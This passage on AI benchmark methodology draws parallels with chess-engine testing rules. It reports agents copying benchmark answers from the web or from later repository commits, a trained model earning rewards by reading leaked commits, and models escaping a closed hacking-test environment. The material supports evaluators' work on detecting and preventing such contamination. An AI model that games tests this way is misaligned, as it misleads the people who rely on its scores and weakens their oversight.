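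The comparison with a book is imperfect. AlphaZero had trained only against itself, so nobody had stored traps for Stockfish in it. It also searched before each move, using time on its clock, and its network could assess positions that had never occurred in training. More importantly, a tester can delete a book file but cannot remove only AlphaZero's opening knowledge, because that knowledge is in the same weights that AlphaZero uses for the rest of the game. If a trained network counted as a book, CCRL's ban on engines that cannot disable their own books would exclude most of today's strongest engines.

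This difficulty predates neural networks. During the 1996 dispute, Kevin Begley doubted that switching off the opening books would work, because a programmer could instead build a prepared opening into the evaluation function.

Testers can still change the opponent's resources or the starting position, and DeepMind did both. It played AlphaZero against a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book, and AlphaZero won that match too. *Recent Alpha zero vs Stockfish 8 match*, by Anger, quotes a Chess.com report that Stockfish then won a substantial number of games with White, so the book seems to have helped. This answers the complaint that only one side had opening knowledge, although critics also disputed the time and memory given to Stockfish in the first match.

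ChessBase (2018) reports that, besides the well-known 100-game match of 2017, DeepMind played twelve matches that each started from a set opening common in human play. Set openings stop a program from steering every game into positions that suit it. In the forum thread *Alphazero news*, one side argued that they would therefore understate AlphaZero's strength. The other side replied that AlphaZero could not steer most games, and that testers should rate it with varied openings like any other engine. But popular openings are also the ones AlphaZero was most likely to have encountered in training. To measure how well a program plays outside familiar openings, testers need unfamiliar positions, such as the rearranged starting positions that CCRL uses for some of its lists.

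A "no lookup" condition can exclude only stores outside a system's weights, such as a book, a tablebase, a document collection or a search tool. The evaluator should list which of these the test excluded. The system still has what it learned in training, so a language model without web access may reproduce the answer to a published question, just as AlphaZero may play a popular opening without a book.

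"No external lookup" is a more accurate name for the narrower condition than "no lookup". This condition is often enough for a comparison claim, because what a model learned in training is part of the model. A claim that the system worked out its answers during the test also needs tasks whose answers were not available when the model was trained.

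## Web search and answers found during the test

An evaluator who gives an agent a web search tool cannot find out beforehand what the web contains, because it changes daily and nobody assembled it for the test. This differs from chess, where a tester can inspect an opening book or a tablebase before the match begins.

The pages a search returns can help an agent in three ways. Some contain facts the task expects the agent to look up, such as the manual for a programming library. Some contain worked solutions to similar problems. Others contain the answer to the test question itself, because someone has posted the questions with their solutions or the task came from a real problem that people have since solved in public.

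Looking up facts during a test is compatible with most claims about an agent, but finding the test's own answer undermines almost all of them, because users mostly bring problems that have no published solution. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives the example of an agent that repairs software. In real work, the agent could not copy someone else's repair of the same fault, because that repair would not exist yet.

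Whether to allow worked solutions to similar problems depends on the claim. Suppose an agent has to break into a computer system. Attackers can read published accounts of similar break-ins, so a ceiling claim about what an attacker could do with the model should let the agent read them too. If the claim is that the model can find an unfamiliar weakness by its own reasoning, those accounts inflate the score. A comparison claim can use either rule, as long as the rule applies to every model. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) likewise count access to information as contamination only when the system uses it to reach the score without the capability that the evaluator claims to measure.

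The model's motives do not affect the measurement. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "cheating" to mean taking shortcuts that a task does not permit, without implying that the model meant to deceive. A model may not have been told the rule. CAISI found that its own instructions for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions, did not forbid looking up published solutions.

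### How often search agents find the answers

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged every source and flagged a question if the agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA.

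Han and colleagues reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, to check whether agents did well on them only because they were easy. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the full score on Humanity's Last Exam. That is small, but Han and colleagues note that two leading models were only 2.2 points apart on this test.

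The check looked only at web addresses, so it missed copies on other sites. To estimate what else might be leaking, Han and colleagues repeated the tests without search, and again with search limited to pages from before each benchmark's release. The strongest agent scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it. Blocking Hugging Face removed little of this gain, while the date limit removed more. The larger drop may have come from losing copies of the questions or from losing newer pages with useful facts.

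Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used a second language model to judge whether each page an agent opened revealed the answer. The table shows their results for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on six sets of medical questions. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of questions for which the agent found the explicit answer.

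| Question set | Search off | Search on | Gain (points) | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |

An agent can copy an answer only if it has found one, so the last column shows the most that copying could have contributed to the gain. Copying can explain at most 0.9 of the 12.2 points gained on MedXpertQA, but it could explain the entire gain on MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions that many websites reproduce. These limits are slightly too low because the judging model missed some leaks. On Medbullets, it caught 83% of the leaks that human reviewers identified.

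Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% for questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying could have added at most about 2 percentage points, which is half their upper figure if they mean percentage points.

They also looked for cases in which the agent found the question or its source article but not the answer. Finding this material did not consistently help. On MedMCQA, the agent did worse on these questions than on others, perhaps because it searches longer when a question is hard. Comparing groups of questions can't separate the effect of the material from the effect of difficulty, so the rerun with Hugging Face blocked is better evidence.

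Finding answers online may raise a score only slightly. Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without.

### Coding tests and repository histories

The leaks are larger in coding tests that use old bugs. SWE-bench, the best known of these, gives an agent a real software project as it stood before a programmer fixed a bug. The agent writes its own fix, and the harness runs the tests that came with the original fix. The bugs come from public projects, so the original fix is usually on GitHub, which hosts the code.

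For some time, the fix was also inside the test environment. Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores every change as a "commit". SWE-bench reset the project's files to an earlier date but left later commits in the repository. An agent that listed the full history could find the commit that fixed the bug it was assigned and copy the change, even without a network connection.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits, but developers kept finding leaks. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes switching to the repaired version and warns that the leak can affect training, since a model trained on the unrepaired tasks tended to earn its rewards by reading later commits. The developer Poolside reported in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that answers to all four agent benchmarks it used could be found, either in leaked commit histories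 or through web search.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) reports the results of CAISI's search through its old test records. At least 0.3% of Cybench runs had succeeded because the model found the solution online. GPT-5 did this three times and OpenAI's older o3 once. The figure was 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for unclear tasks. It came from two runs in which o3 read a newer version of the code. Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits in some runs but never at the fix for its own task.

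In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that newer models looked up answers far more often. Jain works at Cursor, which makes coding software and a model called Composer. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs, usually from the public web and sometimes from the repository's history.

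Jain then built a closed harness that deleted the history and blocked network access except to sites that supply software packages. In this harness, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The pattern was similar on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Closed harness | Drop (points) |
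|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the standard harness but by only 6 in the closed one. More than half of the apparent progress between the two versions therefore came from access to the web and the history. Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by about 3 points in the standard harness and lost to it by more than 4 in the closed one. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, points out that such loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that keep to the intended task.

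Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it promotes its own private coding test as an alternative. But its own model, Composer, had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro. The size of the drop depends on the instructions, because models tried to look up fixes more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping.

The number of lookups is a poor guide to how much they inflate a score. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix on roughly 55% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, yet closing the harness lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks by itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a model copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved and still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

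A closed rerun can understate a model's ability, because it may also remove manuals and other legitimate help. Some results will also change by chance. Dan and colleagues cite another team's rerun in which 186 of a model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Because so few results improved, chance probably explains only a small part of the 186.

The newest models have less to gain from looking up these fixes. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed faulty tasks and blocked network access. Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so web access could have added at most 0.6 points. Tablebases in chess likewise add less to an engine that already plays well without them.

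### Scores with and without tools

Developers often publish two scores for Humanity's Last Exam, one without tools and one with them. A summary of Anthropic's test conditions, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists scores of 56.8% and 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The 7.9-point difference can't be attributed to web search alone, because with tools the model could also run code and work through up to three million tokens, with compaction every 50,000.

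Anthropic blocked the search and page-fetching tools from sites known to discuss the exam. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed every transcript for signs that the tested model had retrieved an answer, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. This rule prevents copied answers from earning credit, but it may also take away points the model would have earned without retrieving the answer.

Anthropic corrected its scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, for two models. For Claude Opus 4.6, an improved check flagged 11 questions that a group of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sites that leaked answers and ran the questions again, and the agents still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 questions, but only 5 were answered correctly in the rerun, and the score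 fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Marking every flagged question wrong without a rerun would have underestimated both models.

The scores with and without tools have to come from the same model. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* lists the later Claude Fable 5 at 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Subtracting that from Mythos Preview's 64.7% with tools would not measure the effect of tools, because the model changed too. Reports of the score with tools should also describe how the developer filtered the searches.

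### Network controls and how they fail

An agent without network access can still find answers inside the test environment, such as in repository histories. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution in a configuration file left accessible. Blocking the environment's network also does not stop a search tool that runs outside it, for example on the developer's servers. Dan and colleagues therefore switched off such tools separately and let the environment contact only the model. Even with these restrictions, a capable agent may break out. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models escaped from the closed environment of a hacking test.

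Many tasks need some internet connection. In CAISI's tests, agents mostly used the internet to install software packages. An allowlist, which permits access only to named sites, can make this possible. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre now runs coding tests fully offline but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install packages and visit a few approved sites.

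Approved sites can leak answers too. In CAISI's coding tests, o3 used a package installer to download the newest version of a library and read the corrected code. Jain's closed harness still allowed package sites, so even its lower scores may include some copied fixes. Restricting an agent to reputable sources may not prevent leaks. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. But Wang and colleagues measured a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

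A blocklist works only against sites that the evaluator knows about. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face require users to request access, but some users had posted unrestricted copies. Some had also removed the "canary string", a marker that lets developers recognise a test and keep it out of training data. Evaluators can search the retrieved pages for the questions' wording, which finds copies at unfamiliar addresses but misses paraphrases.

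Limiting searches by date is unreliable because pages may have missing or incorrect dates. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) concluded that search engines' date filters are not good enough for tests that ask models to "forecast" past events, and recommended dated, frozen copies of the web. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, also advise designers to freeze the test environment and avoid websites that keep changing.

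A frozen copy of web pages gives every model the same material, so it suits claims that compare models. But a copy made after the benchmark's release may include the answers, and an earlier copy may still include the articles used to write the questions. A frozen copy also cannot show how an agent handles a website that has changed since the copy was made.

Evaluators can also write tasks about events that happened after a model's training ended. This keeps the answers out of the model's weights, but a search tool can find an answer as soon as someone publishes it. The date of the test therefore matters as much as the date of the task.

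Keeping the tasks private prevents people from posting copies, but the material behind the questions may still be public. For example, if a private medical test is built from published case reports, those reports are still online. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only one of them, test items appearing in training data. Private tasks can also be hard to run on commercial models, because the questions must pass through the developer's servers. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to use its private questions on Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's rules on keeping user data.

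Evaluators can log every source an agent retrieves to identify questions whose answers it may have found online, then run those questions again. Logging does not prevent these lookups. The log has to include the text of each page, since the page may change later, but this text is difficult to collect from the many commercial research agents that return only a summary and a list of URLs. A log also cannot prove that an agent relied on a page it opened, so evaluators need to read the transcript or repeat the run without that page.

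Because an agent finds answers during a particular run, a benchmark's designers cannot guarantee that later scores are free of contamination. Angulo and colleagues conclude that whoever reports a score should state what happened in that run. The network policy is an essential part of this, and readers often have no easy way to learn it. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading the others' published transcripts.

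### When lookup is part of the job

A blanket ban on web access would make some tests meaningless. Computer-use agents operate browsers and desktop software, and people use them for jobs such as finding current prices or filling in online forms. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that looking things up on the live web is part of the capability such a test measures. They recommend putting a date on both the task and its correct answer so that evaluators can tell whether the answer is still current. They accept an allowlist for tests that run on the evaluator's own copies of websites.

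The live web can also lower a score. Dong and colleagues re-examined 23 failed runs on AssistantBench, a test that sends agents to the open web. Five of the runs failed because of problems such as search engines that no longer worked and checks that block automated visitors. These agents might have succeeded with a frozen copy of the web, but their users will meet the same obstacles.

Rules in the instructions can also cause evaluations to understate capability. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities, CAISI had told models not to look up further details of the vulnerability online, though a human security researcher would normally download and study the program's source code. CAISI's new rule allows this but still forbids using published analyses of the vulnerability and ready-made attack code. CAISI also plans to keep checking which sites agents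 try to use, in case its network limits block legitimate work.

Banning search would have hidden Tongyi DeepResearch's 12-point gain on MedXpertQA, very little of which can have come from copying. The score without search would therefore be misleading in a claim about a medical assistant that will have web access. To remove the few copied answers, the evaluator could block the pages that contained them and rerun those questions, leaving the rest of the web open.

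## Memory within a run and between runs

A system can also look things up in its own earlier work. A chess program stores positions it has analysed, and an agent may keep a record of its steps or notes on past tasks. Memory that lasts for one game or task mostly saves the system from repeating work, but memory that carries over to the next one needs stricter rules because it changes the system during the evaluation.

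### The hash table

Each entry in a chess program's hash table holds a position's score, the depth of the search and the best move. Once the table is full, new entries overwrite old ones, and the program has to repeat some of its work.

Stockfish's developers measured how much a small table lowered version 15.1's Elo rating at two time limits. Each side had either one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move or four minutes plus 2.4 seconds per move. Elo changes are relative to the largest table at each limit, with margins of error between 4 and 13 points.

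| Hash table | One minute: average fill | One minute: Elo | Four minutes: average fill | Four minutes: Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 MB | not tested | not tested | 13% | 0 |
| 128 MB | not tested | not tested | 24% | −1.0 |
| 64 MB | 11% | 0 | 40% | −0.8 |
| 32 MB | 20% | −3.8 | 59% | −12.1 |
| 16 MB | 34% | +0.7 | 77% | −21.4 |
| 8 MB | 51% | −10.7 | 87% | −32.3 |
| 4 MB | 69% | −21.5 | 93% | −52.4 |
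| 2 MB | 83% | −29.5 | 94% | −67.4 |
| 1 MB | 90% | −47.8 | 95% | −95.2 |

At the longer limit, cutting the table from 256 MB to 64 MB caused no measurable loss, but cutting it to 1 MB caused a loss of about 95 points. The loss depends on how full the table gets. A 16 MB table was about a third full in the faster games and caused no loss, but in the slower games it was three-quarters full and caused a loss of 21 points. The right size therefore depends on the thinking time. The developers advise keeping the average fill below 30%.

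Older estimates put the effect at a fixed number of points per doubling of the table. In about 1995, SSDF quoted Kathe Spracklen's estimate of 7 points and had found nothing to contradict it. Muller (2021), in *Effect of Hahtable size*, found that search speed grew with the twelfth root of the table's size, so doubling the table made the program about 6% faster, which he valued at 6 points. Laskos, in *Effect of the Hash Table size*, played 4,000 games between two copies of the engine Houdini 3, one with a 64 MB table and one with a 4 MB table. The larger table added 11 points, or about 3 per doubling.

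In the faster games, Stockfish gained an average of 8 points per doubling of memory, close to Spracklen's estimate. The average is misleading because the effect of a doubling depends on the starting size. In the slower games, Stockfish lost one point when its memory was cut from 256 MB to 128 MB and 28 points when it was cut from 2 MB to 1 MB.

SSDF used Spracklen's estimate to argue that it hardly mattered if one computer had 8 MB of memory and the other had 4. CCRL gives both engines the same amount, which is safer but not perfectly neutral. An engine that searches more positions per second fills its hash table sooner, so a limit of 128 MB may reduce its strength more than a slower engine's.

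### Context limits and compaction

An agent's memory within a run is its context window. Losing part of it can do more harm than losing an entry from a chess program's hash table. The chess program can search the position again, but the agent may be unable to repeat an earlier step, for example because it has since changed the files that a command read. A longer record is not always better, since models often fail to use relevant information in a long text.

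Compaction replaces the record with a summary, but harnesses can also keep the record within the limit in other ways. Truncation drops the oldest messages. Masking keeps the agent's reasoning and commands but replaces old tool output with a placeholder. Retrieval moves old text to a separate store and brings back passages that seem relevant to the current step.

*Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long runs, with harnesses often triggering it well before the context window is full. Its main weakness, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, is that the model writing the summary has to guess what the agent will need later, and the agent cannot tell from the summary alone what is missing or wrong.

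Testing without compaction can also underestimate a model's capability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing multi-step attacks, when the harness used compaction, so a test without it would have understated what an attacker could do with the model. Evaluators making a ceiling claim should therefore include compaction if it helps the model.

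On some coding tasks, compaction makes a much smaller window almost as good as a large one. In *ReFold*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 38 with a window of 256,000 tokens and no compaction. With compaction, it solved 37 at each of the limits of 64,000, 32,000 and 24,000 tokens, and 38 at 16,000. At the lowest limit, the harness summarised the record five times per task on average. Compaction permanently removed about a third of all tool output, so the agent evidently did not need most of what was removed.

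Su and colleagues also compared compaction with five other ways of handling the record at the 16,000-token limit. Only compaction always stayed within the limit. The others exceeded it in 38% to 86% of cases, partly because several shortened only tool output while the agent's messages kept accumulating.

The choice mattered far more on a busy server. With full records, the agent solved 38 tasks when the server ran 8 at a time but only 7 when it ran 48 at a time, because the long records filled the server's memory and fewer tasks finished within the execution limits. With compaction at 16,000 tokens, the agent solved 36 tasks with 48 running at a time. A report that gives only the model and its context window would not show this effect.

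The method can also change which system looks better. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared full records, masking and summaries on all of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 turns. Masking and summaries both kept the last ten turns intact. Each score has a margin of error of three to four points.

| Model | Full record | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
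| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

With summaries instead of full records, most scores changed little, and the cost per task usually fell by about half. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched on, which lost nine points. Gemini scored 7.6 points higher with thinking than without it when given full records, but 4.6 points lower when given summaries. That reversal may be due to chance, but an evaluator who tested only with summaries would have found no benefit from thinking.

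Truncation lowers scores more on questions about long documents, because the model cannot go back and read the missing text. Rao and Jaggi (2026) tested Qwen3 30B on 50 such multiple-choice questions in *BudgetBench*. The model answered 53% correctly with the full text at a limit of 32,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, it scored 33% with truncation and 46% with retrieval. The loss from truncation is clear, but the seven-point loss from retrieval is within the margin of error.

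A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, scored 32% with the full text, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score had little room to fall, and the shorter versions made no measurable difference. A memory method can therefore look harmless when it is tested on a weak model.

The gap between methods also depends on the token limit. On 500 questions about past conversations, GPT-4o mini scored 38.0% with truncation and 64.6% with retrieval at a limit of 2,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, truncation alone reached 65.0%. Testing at only one of these limits would have shown either a large advantage for retrieval or almost none.

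*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) warns that two methods with the same limit may give the model different amounts of text. Different methods can also give the model identical text, as in Rao and Jaggi's coding test, where the prompts were so short that every method supplied the same text at limits of 8,000 tokens and above. Evaluators should therefore record both the limit and what the model received.

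In small tests of memory, chance can easily look like a gain. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether it helped to remind a coding agent of earlier findings that no longer fitted in its context. In the first 48 pairs of runs, the agent solved 29 tasks with the reminder and 25 without it. The difference was about eight percentage points, but about one task in five changed result between repeated runs without the reminder. After 98 pairs, the results showed no measurable effect and ruled out gains of more than about six points.

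### Learning files in chess

CCRL bans learning and makes learning files read-only so that one rated game cannot affect how an engine plays the next. Otherwise, the engine in the last game of a match would differ from the engine in the first, and its rating would be an average over several versions. The rating would also depend on which opponents and openings the engine had already met.

In *Something new ?* (October 2025), Schröder argued that rating lists should allow learning because human players learn from their games and adapt to their opponents. As an example, he played two matches of 1,000 games between the engines PlentyChess 7.0 and Stockfish 17.1. PlentyChess scored 40.5% in the first match and 53.7% in the second, when he gave it a learning file he had prepared. By the Elo formula, this is a gain of about 92 points.

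This shows how much a stored file can add, but not how much PlentyChess can learn. Another forum user pointed out that the engine has no learning function and asked whether the file was really an opening book. Only PlentyChess had a file, and Schröder had not yet tested what happened if both engines learned. Banks, the CCRL tester, said that other users would probably play different openings, so their copies of an engine might learn different things. A rating earned with one learning file may therefore not apply to anyone else's copy.

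### Notes kept across test items

Agents can learn between tasks in a similar way. After each task, the model writes down lessons or useful procedures, and the harness adds some of these notes to later prompts. The model's weights do not change. The score depends on the order of the tasks, because an agent can use only notes from tasks it has already done.

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. They tested Agent Workflow Memory, which saves procedures from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank, which saves more general lessons from successes and failures. GPT-5-mini ran the agent and wrote the notes. Each score is an average of three runs.

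| Condition | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Notes, usual task order | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| Notes, first shuffled order | 49.1% | 49.8% |

ReasoningBank raised the score by 1.5 points in the usual order, which could be due to chance, and lowered it by an average of 4.5 points across the two shuffled orders. The usual order tends to put easier tasks first, which real users don't do, so the agent can collect good notes before it reaches the hard ones.

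Wrong notes can affect many later tasks. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance between two places with a formula for distances on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method and used it again. The agent relied on the formula more often in runs where this happened early. On the GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without notes and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

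Because of such links, the usual margin of error no longer applies. If each of n tasks has a success rate p, and the average correlation between the results of two tasks is r, the standard error of the score is:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n × (1+(n−1)r))

With 812 independent tasks (r = 0) and a success rate of 55%, the standard error is about 1.7 points. If the notes raise r to just 0.005, the standard error increases to about 3.9 points. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the whole sequence several times, starting each time with the same memory, since adding tasks to a single sequence is a poor substitute.

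Notes can also reveal answers. Two bugs in the same software project may need changes to the same function, so a note about the first repair could reveal most of the second. Blocking web access does not prevent this form of contamination. It is acceptable when the evaluation is meant to show how an agent performs over months on one project, but it inflates estimates of how well the agent handles unfamiliar bugs. Rao and Jaggi avoided the problem by resetting memory after every question.

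The marking process can also help the agent. Ye and colleagues used the benchmark's own marking to tell the model that wrote the notes whether each task had succeeded. In a further experiment, they also gave it the marking rules and error messages, and warned it against unsuitable strategies. ReasoningBank's score in the first shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the score without notes. Most users do not mark an agent's work so reliably, so a product claim should not be based on results from notes written with this help.

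### How much notes help

Earlier published gains were larger. Agent Workflow Memory raised a WebArena score from 32.7% to 36.3%, and ReasoningBank raised another from 46.7% to 53.9% on a subset of the tasks. But those agents were weaker, and such results typically came from a single run through the tasks in their usual order. By the time Ye and colleagues repeated the tests, a newer agent could score about 55% without any notes.

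Tests on software repair also show small gains. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three memory systems in four configurations. All solve rates were within 0.4 points of the rate without memory. A second model classified how the agents used each note. It labeled most notes as irrelevant, and more than half of the relevant ones as ignored. Notes that agents acted on helped far more often than they misled, but 23% of the runs with helpful notes still failed.

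One of these systems builds its notes from GitHub issues and repairs, the same kind of material SWE-bench takes its tasks from. An evaluator would need to check that such notes do not contain the repairs being tested. Here, the unchanged scores suggest that any leak added very little.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) gave memory a better chance by choosing 111 coding tasks on which past experience had already helped in a reference setting. Even so, supplying verified experience raised the solve rates of three agents by only 0, 2.4 and 4.5 percentage points, and all three results are compatible with no gain. The second agent did take fewer steps, averaging 66 per task instead of 77, which the solve rate alone would not show.

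The benefit also depends on the model. In *REM* (2026), records of past work helped mid-level coding agents but lowered the strongest agents' scores by several points. Most models had only one run per condition, so the exact pattern is uncertain. Unneeded notes take up space in the context and can distract the agent. Tablebases also help weaker engines more, but they rarely make a strong engine worse.

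Memory can help regardless of task order. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) studied a system that saves time by predicting an agent's next steps. Across three task orders on six benchmarks, the system always predicted more accurately with the best memory setting than without memory. But the best setting sometimes changed with the order, so a ranking of memory methods from one order may not hold in another.

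### When learning is what the test measures

If an assistant is supposed to improve with use, resetting its memory after every task would prevent a test from measuring that improvement. *StreamMemBench* (2026) measures it directly by turning recordings of daily life into pairs of related tasks, in which the first task is meant to help with the second. The system receives the recordings in chronological order and attempts the first task. A simulated user then confirms the response or supplies the missing evidence, and the system stores the exchange before it attempts the second task.

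The evaluator has to state what the memory contains at the start, since results from an empty memory support different claims than results from one filled during development. The evaluator should also report who wrote the notes, what feedback the writer received and whether the system reorganised its memory while no task was running. If the tasks have a natural order, as in StreamMemBench, every system should follow it. Otherwise, the evaluator should run every system on the same set of random orders and report how much the scores vary across them.

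An average over the whole sequence cannot show whether the agent improved. A report should therefore include a learning curve, which plots the score against the number of tasks completed. The curve should show the difference from an agent without memory on the same tasks, because the tasks may get harder. On some of the task sets that Ye and colleagues examined, the success rate of an agent without notes fell from about 75% to below 40% over the sequence. Memory could not have caused that fall, so it came from the tasks. An agent with notes could be learning steadily and still have a falling score.

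Evaluators could apply CCRL's read-only rule in a further test. After the agent completes the sequence, they would give it new tasks and let it read its notes but not change them. Results on one new task then could not affect the next, and comparing them with results from an empty memory would measure how much those notes help. Repeating the test with notes from several runs would show how much the benefit depends on luck.

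## Computation outside the measured turn

A chess clock counts a program's thinking time only on the program's turn, and an agent's token count may start only when the agent receives its task. A system can also do computation outside these periods, which can raise its score or shorten its answers without adding to the recorded time or tokens.

### Pondering

When a chess program finishes a search, it has a line of what it considers best play for both sides. The line starts with the move it is about to play, followed by the reply it expects. The Chessprogramming wiki describes how a program that ponders uses this reply:

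1. The program plays its move, then makes the expected reply on its internal board.
2. It searches the resulting position while the opponent's clock is running.
3. If the opponent plays the expected reply (a "ponder hit"), the program keeps the search. It can answer at once or continue from the depth it has reached.
4. If the opponent plays something else, the program takes back the guess and starts a new search. Part of the old work survives in the hash table and may still be useful.

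The forum user Michel asked in *How much elo is pondering worth?* whether anyone had measured the gain from pondering. Adam Hair answered with a test of the engine Gaviota. Frank Quisinsky had tested Crafty, as he reported in *SWCR-64*, and Laskos later tested Komodo in *Higher than expected by me efficiency of Ponder ON*.

| Engine | Test | Correct guesses | Gain (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty 23.3 | 920 games | not given | 44 |
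| Gaviota 0.86 | 750 games with pondering, 750 without | not given | 66 |
| Komodo 10.3 | 4,000 games against a copy of itself | 65% | 115 |
| Komodo 10.3 | 1,000 games against Stockfish 8 in each condition | 55% | 116 |

The first two figures are rough. Hair, who remembered the Crafty result as 46 points, thought Gaviota's true gain might be nearer 45. Two earlier tests by Quisinsky found gains of only 24 and 29 points, but their 300 and 450 games were too few to rule out a gain of 44.

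For comparison, Laskos also measured how much Komodo gained from twice as much time. Each side had five seconds plus 0.05 seconds per move. Pondering added 115 points, and doubling the time without pondering added 149, so pondering gave 77% of the gain from doubling the time. If strength rises evenly with each doubling, pondering helped Komodo about as much as 70% more time would have, since 2 to the power 0.77 is about 1.7.

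Laskos noticed that 77% is more than Komodo's 65% rate of correct guesses, and concluded that wrong guesses also help by filling the hash table. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because 65% more time, spread evenly over the game, is worth 72% of a doubling, which is within the margin of error for Komodo's 77% (about 71% to 84%).

Other users objected that two copies of one engine can easily predict each other's moves. Laskos then let Komodo ponder against Stockfish 8. Komodo predicted fewer replies correctly, but pondering was still worth 71% of a doubling.

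### Why the gains differ

Most of the difference between 44 and 115 points probably comes from the time limit. In Michel's thread, Laskos estimated that doubling the time adds about 150 points in extremely fast games, 70 in CCRL's blitz games and 35 in games of 40 moves in two hours on eight cores. If pondering is worth 77% of a doubling, it would add about 115, 54 and 27 points respectively.

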